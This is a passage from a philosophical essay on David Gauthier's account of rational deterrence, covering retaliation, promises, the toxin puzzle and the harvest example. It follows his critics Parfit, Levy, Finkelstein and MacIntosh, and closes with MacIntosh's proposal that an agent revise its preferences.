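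A straightforward maximizer could accept all of this. If he could change himself, and the numbers favored it, he would become a constrained maximizer in order to maximize his own utility. But he would deny that it is rational to cooperate once he has changed. A constrained maximizer whose partner is about to cooperate can still get 1 by defecting and only 2/3 by cooperating, and the calculation does not change that. Gauthier needs the further claim that practical rationality is "utility-maximization at the level of dispositions to choose". An act is then rational if it comes from a maximizing disposition, whether or not the act itself maximizes utility.

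### From agreements to threats

A challenger, like a possible partner, decides how to treat someone based on what he thinks she is disposed to do. Being known as someone who carries out threats is worth 9.0 to the defender, compared with 6.4 for remaining as she is. If it is rational to cooperate with a partner one could exploit because having the disposition to do so maximizes one's utility, it should also be rational to retaliate. The new case is harder for Gauthier in one respect. A constrained maximizer who gives up the chance to exploit a partner usually benefits from that partner's cooperation in the same meeting, whereas the defender has to retaliate only when her disposition has failed to protect her.

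In *Retaliation Rationalized*, MacIntosh (1991) finds four arguments in Gauthier's 1984 writing on deterrence. The first concerns only the intention to retaliate. If that intention were irrational, a free and rational agent could never benefit from deterrence, because nobody would believe her threats. But forming the intention maximizes utility, and maximizing acts are rational, so forming it is rational.

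Two more arguments infer that retaliation is rational from the rationality of intending it. The first assumes that nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational. Since the defender can rationally form the intention to retaliate, and ought to form it, retaliation must be rational. The second adds a causal step. The intention is rational only if it would deter, and it would deter only if it would probably lead her to retaliate. If she stays rational, free and well informed, it will lead her to retaliate only if retaliation is rational. So retaliation must be rational.

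MacIntosh says that these sound like bad arguments, because they seem to infer that something is true from the fact that its truth would benefit the defender. One could as easily reason from the act to the intention. Retaliation doesn't maximize, so it is irrational, and if nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, the defender cannot rationally intend to retaliate, however useful that intention would be. Some people reason this way about the morality of deterrence. *Nuclear Intentions* (Dworkin 1985) cites Anthony Kenny, who starts from the claim that using nuclear weapons would be impermissible, and Lewis reports Kenny's conclusion that even forming the intention to use them is wrong. Kenny and Gauthier agree that the intention and the act must have the same status, but they disagree about which one determines the status of the other.

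In his fourth argument, Gauthier tries to settle this by pointing out that people can change their own natures. A straightforward maximizer cannot rationally retaliate, so he cannot credibly threaten to. But suppose he could become what MacIntosh calls a disposition maximizer, someone who first chooses the maximizing disposition and then acts on it. He would then retaliate if attacked. This would deter attacks, so becoming a disposition maximizer would be a maximizing act even by his old standard.

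This still shows only that it is rational to become someone who will retaliate, which Parfit and Lewis accept. To show that retaliating is rational, Gauthier relies on what MacIntosh, following earlier critics, calls the Inheritance Principle: an act inherits its rationality from the disposition or intention to do it. The principle applies unless something has changed that the agent did not allow for when she adopted the disposition. The defender allowed for a one in ten chance of attack, so the principle still applies when she is attacked. Gauthier concedes that she may be acting in an "irrational manner", because she retaliates without deliberating again. He thinks this is no criticism, since it was rational for her to adopt a policy of not doing so.

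It isn't obvious how an intention could pass on its rationality to the act. Forming an intention might be like making a promise to oneself, and promises give us reasons. But MacIntosh points out that the defender in these cases doesn't care about keeping promises to herself, only about minimizing the harm. Levy considers the same idea in the toxin puzzle, where the promise was made only to get rich. He thinks it could at most create a practical obligation to look after one's own interests, which by the next afternoon are best served by not drinking the toxin.

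### Accepting a policy and rejecting its acts

Gauthier's more direct argument is that Lewis was inconsistent, because one cannot accept a deterrent policy and reject the acts it requires. In case they were using "irrational" differently, he explained that by calling an act irrational he meant that it should not be performed. Lewis replied that he used the word the same way and still saw nothing inconsistent in opposite verdicts on two different acts.

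Parfit tries to explain how a policy can be rational when the acts it leads to are not, by asking what the policy needs in order to succeed. A deterrent policy cannot need retaliation, because if the policy succeeds there is no retaliation. He sets this aside as a special feature of deterrence and turns to someone who becomes trustworthy because it is in her interests. She should expect to keep some promises when doing so is bad for her. But for her policy to succeed, she only needs to be trustworthy when others decide whether to deal with her. The later acts that are bad for her are, in Parfit's words, "merely the unwelcome side-effects". If the policy needed them, and the policy was good for her, they could not be bad for her.

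If a medicine is worth taking even though it causes nausea, we may say that the nausea should occur, but only in the sense that things should be such that it occurs. We don't have to think well of the nausea. Parfit says the same about acts that result from a useful disposition. We can consistently agree that things should be such that the defender will retaliate after an attack and call the retaliation irrational.

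A defender of Gauthier might object that retaliation isn't related to the disposition as nausea is to a medicine. Being a threat-fulfiller means being someone who will carry out her threats, so if she lets the attack go, she never had the disposition. Parfit considers this objection in the case of promises and thinks it makes no difference. The benefits depend on how she appeared to others when they dealt with her, and someone can appear trustworthy, and sincerely intend to keep her word, and still break it later. This seems right about human beings. If an agent's dispositions were so fixed and so easy to read that nobody could take her for a threat-fulfiller unless she was going to retaliate, there would be much less of a distinction between the disposition and the act, though retaliating after the attack would still not help to bring about the deterrence.

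Levy examines a more elaborate version of the argument from policies, which Gauthier applied to the toxin puzzle. If you intend to drink the toxin and then drink it, you get a million dollars and a day of pain. If you neither intend to drink it nor drink it, you get nothing. The first course of action is clearly better, and Gauthier concludes that drinking is rational because it is part of that course.

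A third course seems better still: intend to drink, collect the money, and then change your mind. Gauthier replies that you cannot adopt this as a plan. If you expect to change your mind, you don't intend to drink, so you won't get the money. The corresponding plan for the defender would be to become a threat-fulfiller and then not retaliate if attacked, which would be worth 9.4 to her if others could not detect the plan. Gauthier is right that neither plan is open to someone whose intentions others can read. But this only rules out choosing the third course in advance. It does not show that someone who has already won the million ought to drink once the glass is in front of her.

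So Levy argues instead that even if the course that includes drinking is better than the alternative course, it doesn't follow that drinking is better than not drinking. Gauthier says that we should assess the drinking only as part of the whole course, because people who follow through on maximizing courses do better in the long run. Levy answers that they may do better overall even if some of the acts in those courses are irrational.

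Levy also argues that Gauthier uses two standards. Gauthier calls the course rational because its outcome is better than that of the alternative course. By the same standard, drinking should be rational only if its outcome is better than that of not drinking, and it isn't. Gauthier has to hold instead that an act is rational because it is part of a rational course, even if its outcome is no better than that of the alternative act. Levy finds no argument for this in Gauthier's work.

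I think Gauthier could resist the appeal to parity by saying that courses of action and single acts differ enough to need different standards.

But he would then have to explain why acts should be judged by the courses of action they belong to, and that is the claim in dispute. Levy's argument leaves Gauthier's conclusion unproved and rational irrationality possible, but it does not show that the conclusion is false.

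### The benefits of believing Gauthier's view

Gauthier also argued that we would be better off if we accepted his view. In the original version of this argument, he started from the standard theory, on which an act is rational if it is expected to be best for us. He claimed that this theory implies that we should replace it with his own, and concluded that his own is correct. Parfit credits Shelly Kagan with the objection that, whether the standard theory is true or false, the fact that it implies we should believe a rival theory does not support the rival. He raised the same dilemma about believing it rational to keep promises when doing so is worse for us.

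Darwall sees a similar tension. He thinks the considerations that lead Gauthier towards a maximizing theory threaten to undermine his attack on it. If we should choose dispositions by their results because getting what we want is valuable, it is hard to see why that value shouldn't also give us a reason when we choose acts.

Gauthier later dropped the first step and argued for his view directly. According to Parfit, he still relied on the claim that believing the view would be good for us, which doesn't make it true, just as it didn't in the case of the hypnotist. Gauthier imagines a demon who rewards people for certain beliefs about rationality, and he says that it would then be rational to hold false ones. Parfit adds that different people might benefit from contradictory beliefs, which could not both be true. If usefulness is all that supports Gauthier's view, he has shown at most that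 the rationality of keeping costly promises is a useful illusion.

It is also doubtful that Gauthier's view is more useful than the standard theory, which already implies that we should acquire maximizing dispositions if we can. Gauthier replied, at least about deterrence, that someone who believed retaliation irrational could not form the intention to retaliate. Parfit grants that this might be harder for her, and that she might need drugs or hypnosis where a believer in Gauthier's view could simply decide. But to become such a believer, she would first have to accept that a pointless and suicidal act is rational, and if her only reason is that the belief would help her, she may need hypnosis for that too.

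Gauthier thought his view had the further advantage of not making practical rationality a curse. He admitted that cognitive rationality could still be a curse if someone directly rewarded bad reasoning about facts, and he thought no theory could avoid this. Parfit points out that a theory could easily avoid it by calling any reasoning rational if it is in our interests. Nobody would think this an improvement, and Parfit concludes that we can't object to a theory on the ground that rational people sometimes do worse.

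### The best disposition after an attack

Someone can accept that acts should express maximizing dispositions and still ask when the disposition has to be maximizing. In *Gauthier on Deterrence*, Vorobej (1986) considers two nuclear powers in the same positions as the defender and the challenger, and sets aside cases where something external fixes the response before the attack.

MacIntosh reports that Vorobej accepts both of Gauthier's main claims, that acts are rational if they express maximizing dispositions and that they inherit their rationality from those dispositions. Before an attack, the maximizing disposition for our defender is to retaliate. After an attack, keeping that disposition will leave her with 0, while replacing it with a disposition to let attacks go will leave her with 4. The peaceful disposition is now the maximizing one, so by Gauthier's standard she should let the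 attack go. The Inheritance Principle then counts against his view, because it implies that if the disposition to retaliate were rational, retaliating would be rational too. Since retaliating isn't rational, neither is the disposition.

One reply open to Gauthier is that the defender already took the possibility of an attack into account when she chose her disposition, so considering it again afterwards counts it twice. MacIntosh answers that her situation has changed. When she chose, her choice could have led to either deterrence or retaliation. Now deterrence has failed, and her disposition can only produce more harm.

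Another reply is that a disposition maximizer stands by her old choices rather than choosing again at every moment, because otherwise nobody would fear her. But the same question arises about being that kind of person, since after an attack it would be better for her to be someone who drops dispositions that have become useless. Gauthier can object that this assumes she should assess her dispositions by what now serves her preferences, when she should assess them by the disposition she rationally chose. MacIntosh replies that the only reason to use that disposition as the standard was that it maximized, and it no longer does.

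MacIntosh brings out the difficulty by distinguishing three times: before the attack, just after it, and the moment of retaliation. Before the attack, Gauthier's principle recommends a disposition to retaliate at the third time, but just after the attack it recommends a disposition not to. The defender cannot follow both recommendations. Gauthier could say that only the first time counts, but MacIntosh sees no way to justify this that isn't ad hoc. The defender would benefit if only the first time counted, because her threats would then be credible. That gives her a reason to make her disposition hard to shed, but it doesn't show that she would be wrong to shed it if she could.

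### Three versions of the principle

Parfit reaches the same problem by trying to state Gauthier's view so that it gives acceptable results in the island case, where a man who has made himself a threat-ignorer keeps a coconut and dies. He considers three principles, which differ over what we must have reason to believe about a disposition for acting on it to be rational.

| Principle | What we must have reason to believe | Rational to keep the coconut? | Rational if the disposition once saved his life? |
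|---|---|---|---|
| (A) | When we acquired the disposition, that acquiring it would make our lives go better | Yes | Yes |
| (B) | Now, that acquiring it did make our lives go better | No | Yes |
| (C) | Now, that having it is making our lives go better | No | No |

Gauthier at first accepted (A) and its consequence that the man should keep the coconut. He later moved to (B), the view that we don't have to act on a disposition once we know acquiring it was a mistake. When the master threatens to explode the bomb, the man can see that becoming a threat-ignorer has turned out badly, so (B) does not imply that he should refuse.

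Parfit then changes the story so that the man would have died some time ago if he had not become a threat-ignorer, perhaps by obeying a fatal order. In this version, his disposition has done him more good than harm, even though it is about to kill him, so (B) implies that he should let it kill him. Parfit grants that when we have gained from being trustworthy, there is some appeal in staying loyal to a promise that has become a burden. He sees no such appeal in dying for a disposition to ignore threats because it was once useful.

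Parfit adds that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so the man knows that he will soon be free if he hands over the coconut. This answers the objection that death is no great loss if the alternative is slavery. Parfit shows that, even on Gauthier's own theory, it is now rational for the man to try to lose his disposition, because it would be in his interests to have a further disposition to lose dispositions when they become disastrous. But if it would be irrational to keep the disposition, it is hard to see why it must be rational to act on it.

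Gauthier can't avoid this problem by saying that the man should have chosen a disposition to ignore threats except when doing so would be disastrous. Gauthier pointed out that any such exception might have made the disposition less valuable in advance. If we allowed exceptions here, we would also have to allow them for trustworthiness, but Gauthier wants people to remain trustworthy even when keeping a promise is worse for them.

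The remaining option is (C), which lets the man hand over the coconut. Parfit thinks Gauthier seemed to accept (C) when he discussed the robbery, since he said that the father's temporary madness was the rational disposition for the situation and that the resulting acts were rational. But in the version where the robber needs no convincing, the father still beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. These acts now only do harm, yet (C) makes them rational as long as the benefit of being mad outweighs that harm.

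On Gauthier's view, a person could act rationally while trying to defeat his own aims. Parfit finds this very hard to believe. Even Hume, who thought that reason has little to say about our aims, required that a rational act be an attempt to achieve them. Gauthier replied that "rationality" is a technical term in this debate, so intuitions about the word don't count. But he also said that the case shows some of our ordinary ideas about rationality to be mistaken, and he could not show that by giving the word a new meaning.

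(C) has a worse defect for Gauthier's larger project. It requires that a disposition be in our interests when we act on it, but being trustworthy may be in our interests only while we are negotiating. Sometimes we are negotiating a new agreement when we must keep an old one, and then the argument still works. But if someone can break a promise quickly and secretly, it would be better for her to lose her trustworthiness just long enough to do so, and (C) implies that breaking the promise would be rational. Gauthier could deny that anyone can be sure of keeping such a breach secret, but he would then be relying on the ancient claim that honesty is the best policy, and would not need a new theory of rationality.

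Once deterrence has failed, (C) supports retaliation only if the defender's reputation for it still protects her from something else. (B) supports it only if her disposition has already prevented enough attacks to outweigh what she will lose by retaliating. Only (A) makes it rational for her to carry out every failed threat that was worth the risk when she bound herself to it, and Gauthier had given up (A) by the time of *Assure and Threaten* (1994).

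## Gauthier's second view: a failed threat is worth carrying out only if the policy still pays overall

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier gave up his earlier defence of retaliation but kept his defence of promises. He had argued in 1984 that if committing yourself to an act maximizes your expected utility, it is rational to do it when the time comes. He now held that you should honour a commitment only if, when you have to act, you still expect to end up at least as well off as if you had never made it. Most promises meet this condition, but a failed threat meets it only if it belongs to a policy whose benefits outweigh the loss from carrying out the threat.

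### The harvest

Gauthier starts from a story adapted from Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week, and her neighbour's a week after that. Each would do better harvesting both crops together than working alone. The neighbour will help her next week if he expects her to help him in return. But once he has helped her, helping him would only make her worse off. She is about to sell the farm and retire to Florida, so she has no reputation to protect, and she doesn't care about him. If she always does what will make her life go best from then on, she will stay at home when his turn comes. He knows this, so he leaves her to harvest alone.

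Lying won't work, because he is a good judge of sincerity and she is a poor deceiver, so she has to give him a sincere assurance. (Gauthier prefers "assurance" to "promise", which has moral connotations he wants to keep out of the argument.) But she can't sincerely assure him that she will do something she expects to have sufficient reason not to do.

Gauthier rejects the suggestion that a rational person who does worse than she might have done is still doing as well as she can, given that she is rational, in the way that a bad liar does as well as a bad liar can. Unlike a bad liar, who lacks an ability, a rational person can do any of the acts open to her and uses her reasons to choose among them. If she acts on her reasons successfully and still does worse than she might have done, he thinks she has probably misunderstood what her reasons are.

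He proposes that she has a reason to help her neighbour because helping him is part of the best course of action available to her. As in the toxin puzzle, she can't plan to give a sincere assurance and then break it. She also can't expect this reason to count for less once her own crops are in, because then she couldn't sincerely give the assurance now.

### Why not make oneself irrational?

Gauthier imagines an objector, who he says might be Parfit. The objector thinks it would be irrational for the farmer to return the help but rational for her to convince herself that returning it is rational, so that she could give a sincere assurance.

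Gauthier thinks this view owes its appeal to a parallel with useful false beliefs. The objector supposes that acts, like beliefs, have a fixed standard, which for acts is whether they make one's life go best from then on. The objector also supposes that it can be useful to reason in ways that lead one to fall short of this standard. Gauthier denies that single acts have any such standard. We want our lives to go well, and a way of deliberating affects this both through the acts it leads us to do and through the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance. So he calls a way of deliberating rational if using it has the best overall effect on one's life, and an act rational if someone who deliberated in that way would choose it.

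Gauthier complains that, on the objector's view, someone who deliberates perfectly will defeat her own aim, and can avoid this only by corrupting her reasoning. He doesn't accuse the objector of contradicting himself. The objector would have her adopt a supposedly irrational way of deliberating, which is roughly the one Gauthier calls rational. Gauthier sees no reason to accept an account on which deliberation defeats itself if it need not.

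Parfit had already denied that it is a fault in a theory if people do better by not following it, so he need not accept this argument. The argument also depends on Gauthier's own account avoiding the problem.

### The test for honouring a commitment

Gauthier first defines when an act fits with what a person has already done. He calls an act intentionally compatible with her earlier acts if she could have done each of them intentionally while consciously intending to do this one. For example, staying at home is compatible with having bought a plane ticket to Boston, because a person could have bought the ticket without intending to use it. But the farmer could not have given her neighbour a sincere assurance while intending to break it, so staying at home is incompatible with her assurance.

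It is sometimes rational to act in a way that is incompatible with something we have done. Suppose a man sincerely promises to meet someone tomorrow, come what may, forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. If missing the meeting would be only a minor nuisance to the other person, it is clearly rational for him to miss it, whether or not it is morally right.

Requiring compatibility only with earlier acts that were themselves rational would be too lax. A buyer might offer $100 for something when he should have realised that the owner would accept $50. Because the offer was a mistake, this requirement would let him take the goods and refuse to pay. But if sellers knew he thought this way, they would not deal with him, and he would lose a purchase worth $100 to him.

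Gauthier's solution is to ask whether the commitment was better than none, not whether it was the best available. The agent compares how well her life will go if she does the best act compatible with her commitment with how well it would have gone if she had not committed herself. If the first is at least as good as the second, she should honour the commitment. If it is worse, the commitment was foolish and she should do whatever is now best for her, which might still be to honour it if breaking it would ruin her reputation. So the buyer should pay his $100, and the man with the interview should miss the meeting.

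Suppose that harvesting alone is worth 5 to the farmer, exchanging help is worth 8, and taking help without returning it is worth 10. When her neighbour's crops are ready, she can get 8 by helping or 10 by staying at home. On the ordinary theory she should stay at home, but on Gauthier's test she should help, because 8 is more than the 5 she would have had without the assurance. If they both know that she deliberates in this way, she can give the assurance and he can rely on it.

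The test also implies that someone who has won the million should drink the toxin, which Levy disputed. Gauthier replies to people who find this absurd that they would probably let someone tie them to a couch all night, with a tube to deliver the toxin in the morning, if this would win them the money. He argues that it must then be better to decide to drink and get a night's sleep, and he thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". But the person on the couch has no choice to make in the morning, so the example shows only that it is worth making sure that one will drink, and the objector agrees with that.

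Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, classes this view as a "Commitment account", on which an intention can give someone a reason to act without the help of any desire or preference. He takes an example from Howard Sobel, who offers you a nickel if you now intend to hand him a red pencil in five minutes. You keep the nickel whether or not you hand over the pencil. Sobel complained that, on Gauthier's view, intending to hand it over makes doing so rational as if by magic. Mintoff agrees that the main task for anyone who holds such a view is to explain how an intention can do this. But he thinks the rival explanations fail, so this one deserves a closer look. Gauthier's explanation is that people who treat their commitments as reasons can make commitments that others cannot. That is a good reason to be such a person, but Gauthier and Parfit disagree about whether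 it is also a reason to hand over the pencil.

### Why a failed threat is different

Gauthier tells another farming story about threats. Two farmers on the same lane have shared the work of maintaining the stretch they both use. The one who lives farther from the road realises that the other would maintain it alone if she had to, and he proposes to stop helping. She threatens to let the lane fall into disrepair if he does. Disrepair would be worse for him than doing his share, but also worse for her than doing all the work herself.

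Suppose he stops anyway. If she carries out the threat, she will have no usable lane. If she had never made it, he would also have stopped, and she would be maintaining the lane alone, which she prefers to having no usable lane. So carrying out the threat would leave her worse off than if she had not made it, and by Gauthier's test she should not carry it out. Since she can see this in advance, she can't sincerely make the threat.

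The same is true of threats in general. When someone's promise succeeds, the other person does his part first, so she already has the benefit when she has to do hers. But she has to carry out a threat only if it has failed, and then she has gained nothing from it to offset the loss. If the defender retaliates after an attack, she gets 0. If she had not made herself a threat-fulfiller, she would have expected 6.4, and she would have had 4 even if the challenger had attacked.

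On Gauthier's earlier theory, the defender should retaliate anyway, because she had allowed for the chance that her threat would fail. He now says that this ignores what she has learned from the attack. She adopted the disposition because she believed it was her best course of action, and she now knows it wasn't. Even a threatener who thought her threat would probably fail learns something, because she did not know that it would.

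Calling her belief mistaken is misleading, since she made a good bet and lost. But Gauthier doesn't need to show that the bet was bad. If honouring a commitment is justified by being better off for having made it, she isn't justified in honouring hers, because she is now worse off.

Gauthier admits that this conclusion is embarrassing, because he had defended deterrence more than once, but he would not be entirely unhappy to find that he had been wrong.

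### Risky assurances

The test also rules out some useful promises. In Gauthier's example, the farmer has a 0.8 chance of getting 8 from exchanging help and a 0.2 chance of getting 0. She will find out which only after her neighbour has helped her. If she gives an unconditional assurance, she can expect 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4, which is better than the 5 she gets by harvesting alone, so it seems that she should give it.

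But if she is unlucky, returning the help will leave her with 0, when she would have had 5 if she had given no assurance. By the test, she should then break her word. So the only assurance she can sincerely give is that she will return the help if things turn out well for her. The neighbour gets 10 if she returns his help, 0 if she doesn't, and 9 if he harvests alone. A conditional assurance is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 to him, so he prefers to work alone, and they both lose an exchange that each had good reason to want.

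Finkelstein (1999), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, concludes that the important difference is between safe commitments and risky ones, not between assurances and threats. She imagines that the billionaire offers only a one-in-a-hundred chance of a million dollars, and that the toxin causes only a few hours of headache. You think this is a good bet, form the intention to drink, and learn at midnight that you have lost. In the original puzzle, Gauthier thought it didn't matter that drinking could no longer affect whether you got the money. If he was right, Finkelstein argues, it shouldn't matter here either, because you got the chance you bargained for.

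Finkelstein therefore proposes to count an increased chance of a benefit as a benefit in its own right. On her view, it is rational to carry out a failed threat if the chance it gave you was worth more than the full cost of carrying it out. In her example, Abigail wants to stop Burt from applying for a job and threatens to tell his wife that he is having an affair. Stopping him would be worth $1,000 to Abigail, and telling his wife would cost her $300, since she is the one he is having the affair with. The threat lowers the probability that he applies from 0.8 to 0.6, so the chance it gives her is worth $200. Her expected cost in advance is 0.6 × $300 = $180, which is less than $200, so the threat is rational on Gauthier's first view. But if the threat fails, carrying it out will cost her the full $300, which is more than $200, so on Finkelstein's test she should not make it.

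Our defender's threat also fails this test, though not by much. She is 6 better off when the challenger leaves her alone than when he attacks and she doesn't retaliate. The threat lowers the probability of attack by 0.5, so that reduction is worth 3 to her, but retaliating makes her 4 worse off. If retaliating made her only 2 worse off, Finkelstein would say she should retaliate, but Gauthier's new test would still forbid it.

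The disagreement depends on whether a chance is worth anything to someone who knows that it came to nothing. Finkelstein points out that some courts have compensated patients for losing a chance of recovery, which gives her some support. But Gauthier has a reason to treat the two cases differently, because his agent wants her life to go well. A farmer whose neighbour has helped her has her crops harvested, while a chance that came to nothing has made the agent's life no better. Finkelstein also concedes that her argument could be reversed. Someone who is sure that it would be irrational to drink after losing the gamble may decide that it was irrational to drink in the original puzzle too.

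### Policies of making threats

Gauthier tries to justify carrying out some threats, and some risky assurances, by treating them as parts of a larger policy. A firm might adopt a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. On a particular occasion, retaliating may be bad for the firm, even counting the effect on its reputation. But if the officers adopted the policy as a whole, they should compare their position with what they would have expected without any such policy. If the policy has benefited the firm enough on other occasions, they should retaliate on this one.

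Suppose our defender expects to meet ten challengers and adopts a policy of threatening each of them and retaliating if a threat fails. As she expected, nine challengers leave her alone and the tenth attacks. If she retaliates, her total is 9 × 10 + 0 = 90. Without the policy, she would have expected 10 × 6.4 = 64. She is better off with the policy, even counting the retaliation, so by Gauthier's test she should retaliate.

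There is no next challenger here, so Gauthier's point differs from the familiar one that a defender should retaliate to frighten the next challenger. If she lets the last attack go, her total will be 94, but Gauthier tells her to retaliate and accept 90 because it is more than 64. Parfit would object, as he did in the coconut case, that she already has the policy's benefits, and that it is hard to see why she should accept a loss for them now. Gauthier can answer only that someone who reasoned this way could not have sincerely adopted the policy.

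The policy fails to justify some threats that are good bets. Suppose again that retaliating would leave the defender with −100, but that the threat is now so effective that challengers attack with probability 0.01. The expected value of each encounter is then 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = 8.9, which is well above 6.4. But if one of her ten threats fails, retaliating will bring her total to 90 − 100 = −10, whereas she would have expected 64 without the policy. So she should not retaliate. Since she knows this beforehand, she can't sincerely make the threat, even though it would very probably have protected her.

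Gauthier calls a threat apocalyptic if carrying it out would bring utter disaster on the person who made it. He concludes that a rational agent can't sincerely and knowingly make such a threat, and that rational deterrence has limits he had previously failed to recognise. Whether a policy's benefits outweigh the loss from carrying out a threat depends on how long the policy lasts. A defender who had already deterred thirty challengers could lose 100 by retaliating once and still have 200, slightly more than the 198.4 she would have expected from thirty-one encounters without the policy. Nuclear retaliation is different because it might leave nobody to benefit from the policy afterwards.

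Even modest threats cause difficulty if they fail early or too often. According to Finkelstein, Gauthier later accepted an objection that Mintoff made to the appeal to policies. If the very first threat fails, the policy has produced no benefits yet, and nothing guarantees that it ever will. In our original example, a defender whose first challenger attacks still has some reason to continue, because she can expect 9 × 9.0 = 81 from the other nine, which is more than 64. But the chance that at least four of the ten will attack is slightly more than one in a hundred. If the fourth attack comes in the last encounter, retaliating will leave her with 60, less than she would have expected without the policy. By the reasoning that rules out apocalyptic threats, she can't sincerely adopt a policy that would require her to retaliate even then. She could make an exception for very bad luck, but then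 a challenger who had seen three of her threats fail could safely attack at the end. This problem is smaller than the one about apocalyptic threats, but it means that Gauthier's second view does not support becoming a threat-fulfiller in the full sense, someone who always carries out her threats.

### No account works from every point in time

At the end of the paper, Gauthier admits that on his second view, being rational still doesn't always serve the agent's aim. Someone might need to make an apocalyptic threat to save herself, but be unable to make it because she is rational. On his first view she could make the threat, but if it failed she would knowingly bring disaster on herself, which is also contrary to her aim. Her reasonable expectations may change between making a commitment and having to honour it. He concludes that no account of reasons can guarantee that acting on them will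 seem best from every point in time.

This weakens Gauthier's case against the objector who would make himself irrational. On Gauthier's view too, the defender with the −100 threat would gain 2.5 per encounter if she could make herself irrational enough to carry it out. In a footnote he allows that he may be entitled to claim only that his account minimizes this problem.

MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, asks whether the second view was worth giving up the first. He points out that the new view protects the agent from an unlikely disaster by exposing her to a likely one, since without the threat she will probably be attacked. He thinks Gauthier has moved from maximizing expected value to avoiding the worst possible outcome, at least in choosing intentions. Gauthier can say that someone who keeps a promise is at least better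 off than if she had never made it. But she also passes up a larger available benefit, and MacIntosh thinks this sacrifice differs only in degree from that of someone who retaliates. He finds neither view clearly more intuitive.

MacIntosh also argues that the second view is incoherent. Suppose the defender could have someone brainwash her into wanting revenge. According to MacIntosh, the view implies both that she should, because refusing would make her life go worse, and that she should not, because it would give her an intention that is irrational on that view. The contradiction follows only if it is irrational to do anything that would cause one to have an irrational intention. Gauthier claimed that a rational agent cannot form such an intention, because she sees the reasons against acting on it. He could consistently add that she should let someone brainwash her, but he would then agree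 with Parfit about the cases where most is at stake.

### Do Gauthier's theories differ from the ordinary one?

MacIntosh's most serious criticism is that both of Gauthier's theories end up approving the same acts as the ordinary theory. In 1991 he argued that the defender should choose her disposition again after an attack, and he now extends that argument to promises. Once the neighbour has helped, the farmer already has what her assurance was meant to secure. If she forms a new intention to stay at home and acts on it, she will get 10 instead of 8. The new intention leaves her better off than she would be without it, so she should form it. The neighbour can foresee this, so he won't help her in the first place.

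Gauthier replied to MacIntosh in a letter that an agent who would go back on her commitments in this way does not deliberate in the most advantageous way, because others would know her commitments were empty. MacIntosh agrees, but he doubts that anyone can come to deliberate in the most advantageous way by changing only how she chooses while keeping the same aims.

The criticism seems to misdescribe what the 1994 test implies. Under that test, the farmer may consider only options compatible with her assurance, as long as keeping it leaves her at least as well off as if she had not given it. She need not assess each new intention by itself. Staying at home is incompatible with the assurance, and keeping it gives her 8 rather than the 5 she would have had without giving it, so she should help. The ordinary theory implies that she should stay at home, so the two theories do not support the same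 acts.

MacIntosh can reply that the farmer should now reconsider the test itself, since using it from now on will make her life go worse. Gauthier would answer that we should judge a way of deliberating by its effect on a whole life, including the help it has already made possible. Judging it only by its future effects applies the ordinary theory to ways of deliberating instead of to acts, and Gauthier rejects that theory.

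So the argument doesn't refute Gauthier, but it leaves him with something to explain. When a threat fails, he lets the agent take account of what she has learned since making it. When a promise succeeds, she has also learned that she already has the benefit and can keep it even if she breaks her promise. He thinks only the first discovery should change what she does, because only then is she worse off than if she had made no commitment. This rule lets people make useful promises and keeps them from carrying out ruinous threats. It is less clear why someone who only wants her life to go as well as possible should be satisfied with doing better than she would have without the commitment, when she could do better still.

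MacIntosh thinks the difficulty arises because Gauthier changes how the agent deliberates but not what she desires. Whenever she reconsiders, those desires give her reason to break the commitment, so MacIntosh concludes that she should have changed the desires themselves.

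## MacIntosh: the agent should change what it wants

Gauthier and his critics argue about which intentions and acts are rational for a defender whose preferences stay the same. MacIntosh thinks the question is whether the defender's preferences are themselves rational. She now prefers not to retaliate if attacked. If preferring to retaliate would better serve her present preferences, she should come to prefer it. Retaliating after an attack will then best satisfy her new preferences, so she can sincerely intend it without any new theory of rational action.

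MacIntosh (1991), in *Preference's Progress*, turns this into a general principle. A choice is rational if it best satisfies the preferences the agent has when choosing, provided those preferences are rational. A set of preferences is rational unless having a different set would better satisfy the original one. Most preferences pass this test, because people try to bring about what they want, so wanting something usually makes it more likely. The defender's preferences fail it, because challengers attack her more often when they know she would rather not retaliate.

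### The defender's new preferences

Suppose the defender comes to want retaliation for its own sake, strongly enough that the value of retaliating after an attack rises from 0 to 5.

| What happens | Value by her old preferences | Value by her new preferences |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10 | 10 |
| Attack, no retaliation | 4 | 4 |
| Attack, then retaliation | 0 | 5 |

After an attack, she now gets 5 by retaliating and 4 by holding back, so she retaliates. Challengers who know her preferences can predict this, so they attack with probability 0.1 instead of 0.6. By her old preferences, changing is worth 9.0, the same as becoming a threat-fulfiller, compared with 6.4 for staying as she is. The 9.0 doesn't include the 5 because she does not yet value retaliation when she decides whether to change.

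Her declaration that she will retaliate is now a warning rather than a threat, so she only has to let others know what she wants.

The defender's new desire has to be for retaliation itself. If she wanted to retaliate only to deter attacks, she would lose interest as soon as deterrence failed. MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, distinguishes what a person wants from her reason for coming to want it. Philosophers usually recognise three reasons for wanting something: it is objectively valuable, it has a feature one already wants things to have, or it would bring about something one already wants. MacIntosh adds a fourth, that wanting it might itself bring about something one already wants. The defender can therefore come to want retaliation because wanting it would help deter attacks, and still want it for its own sake.

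Some challengers may have been certain to attack whatever she was like, and retaliating against them would serve no purpose even as part of a policy. MacIntosh therefore recommends a desire to retaliate only against attackers whom her readiness to retaliate made less likely to attack. Suppose that half of the remaining attacks come from challengers whom nothing could have deterred, and that she can identify them afterwards. If she spares them, the change is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.05 × 4 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.2 by her old preferences, slightly more than if she retaliated against every attacker. An attack doesn't by itself show that nothing could have deterred the attacker, because a threat can make an attack less likely without preventing it.

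Agreements raise a similar problem. Suppose two people in a Prisoner's Dilemma each come to like mutual cooperation best, valuing it at 40, exploiting the other at 30, mutual defection at 20 and being exploited at 10. If each must act without knowing what the other has done, and thinks the other equally likely to cooperate or defect, then cooperating and defecting both have an expected value of 25. MacIntosh concludes that each must want to perform the act of cooperating as well as want the cooperative outcome, at least with anyone who has matching preferences.

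### Is she rational, or only consistent?

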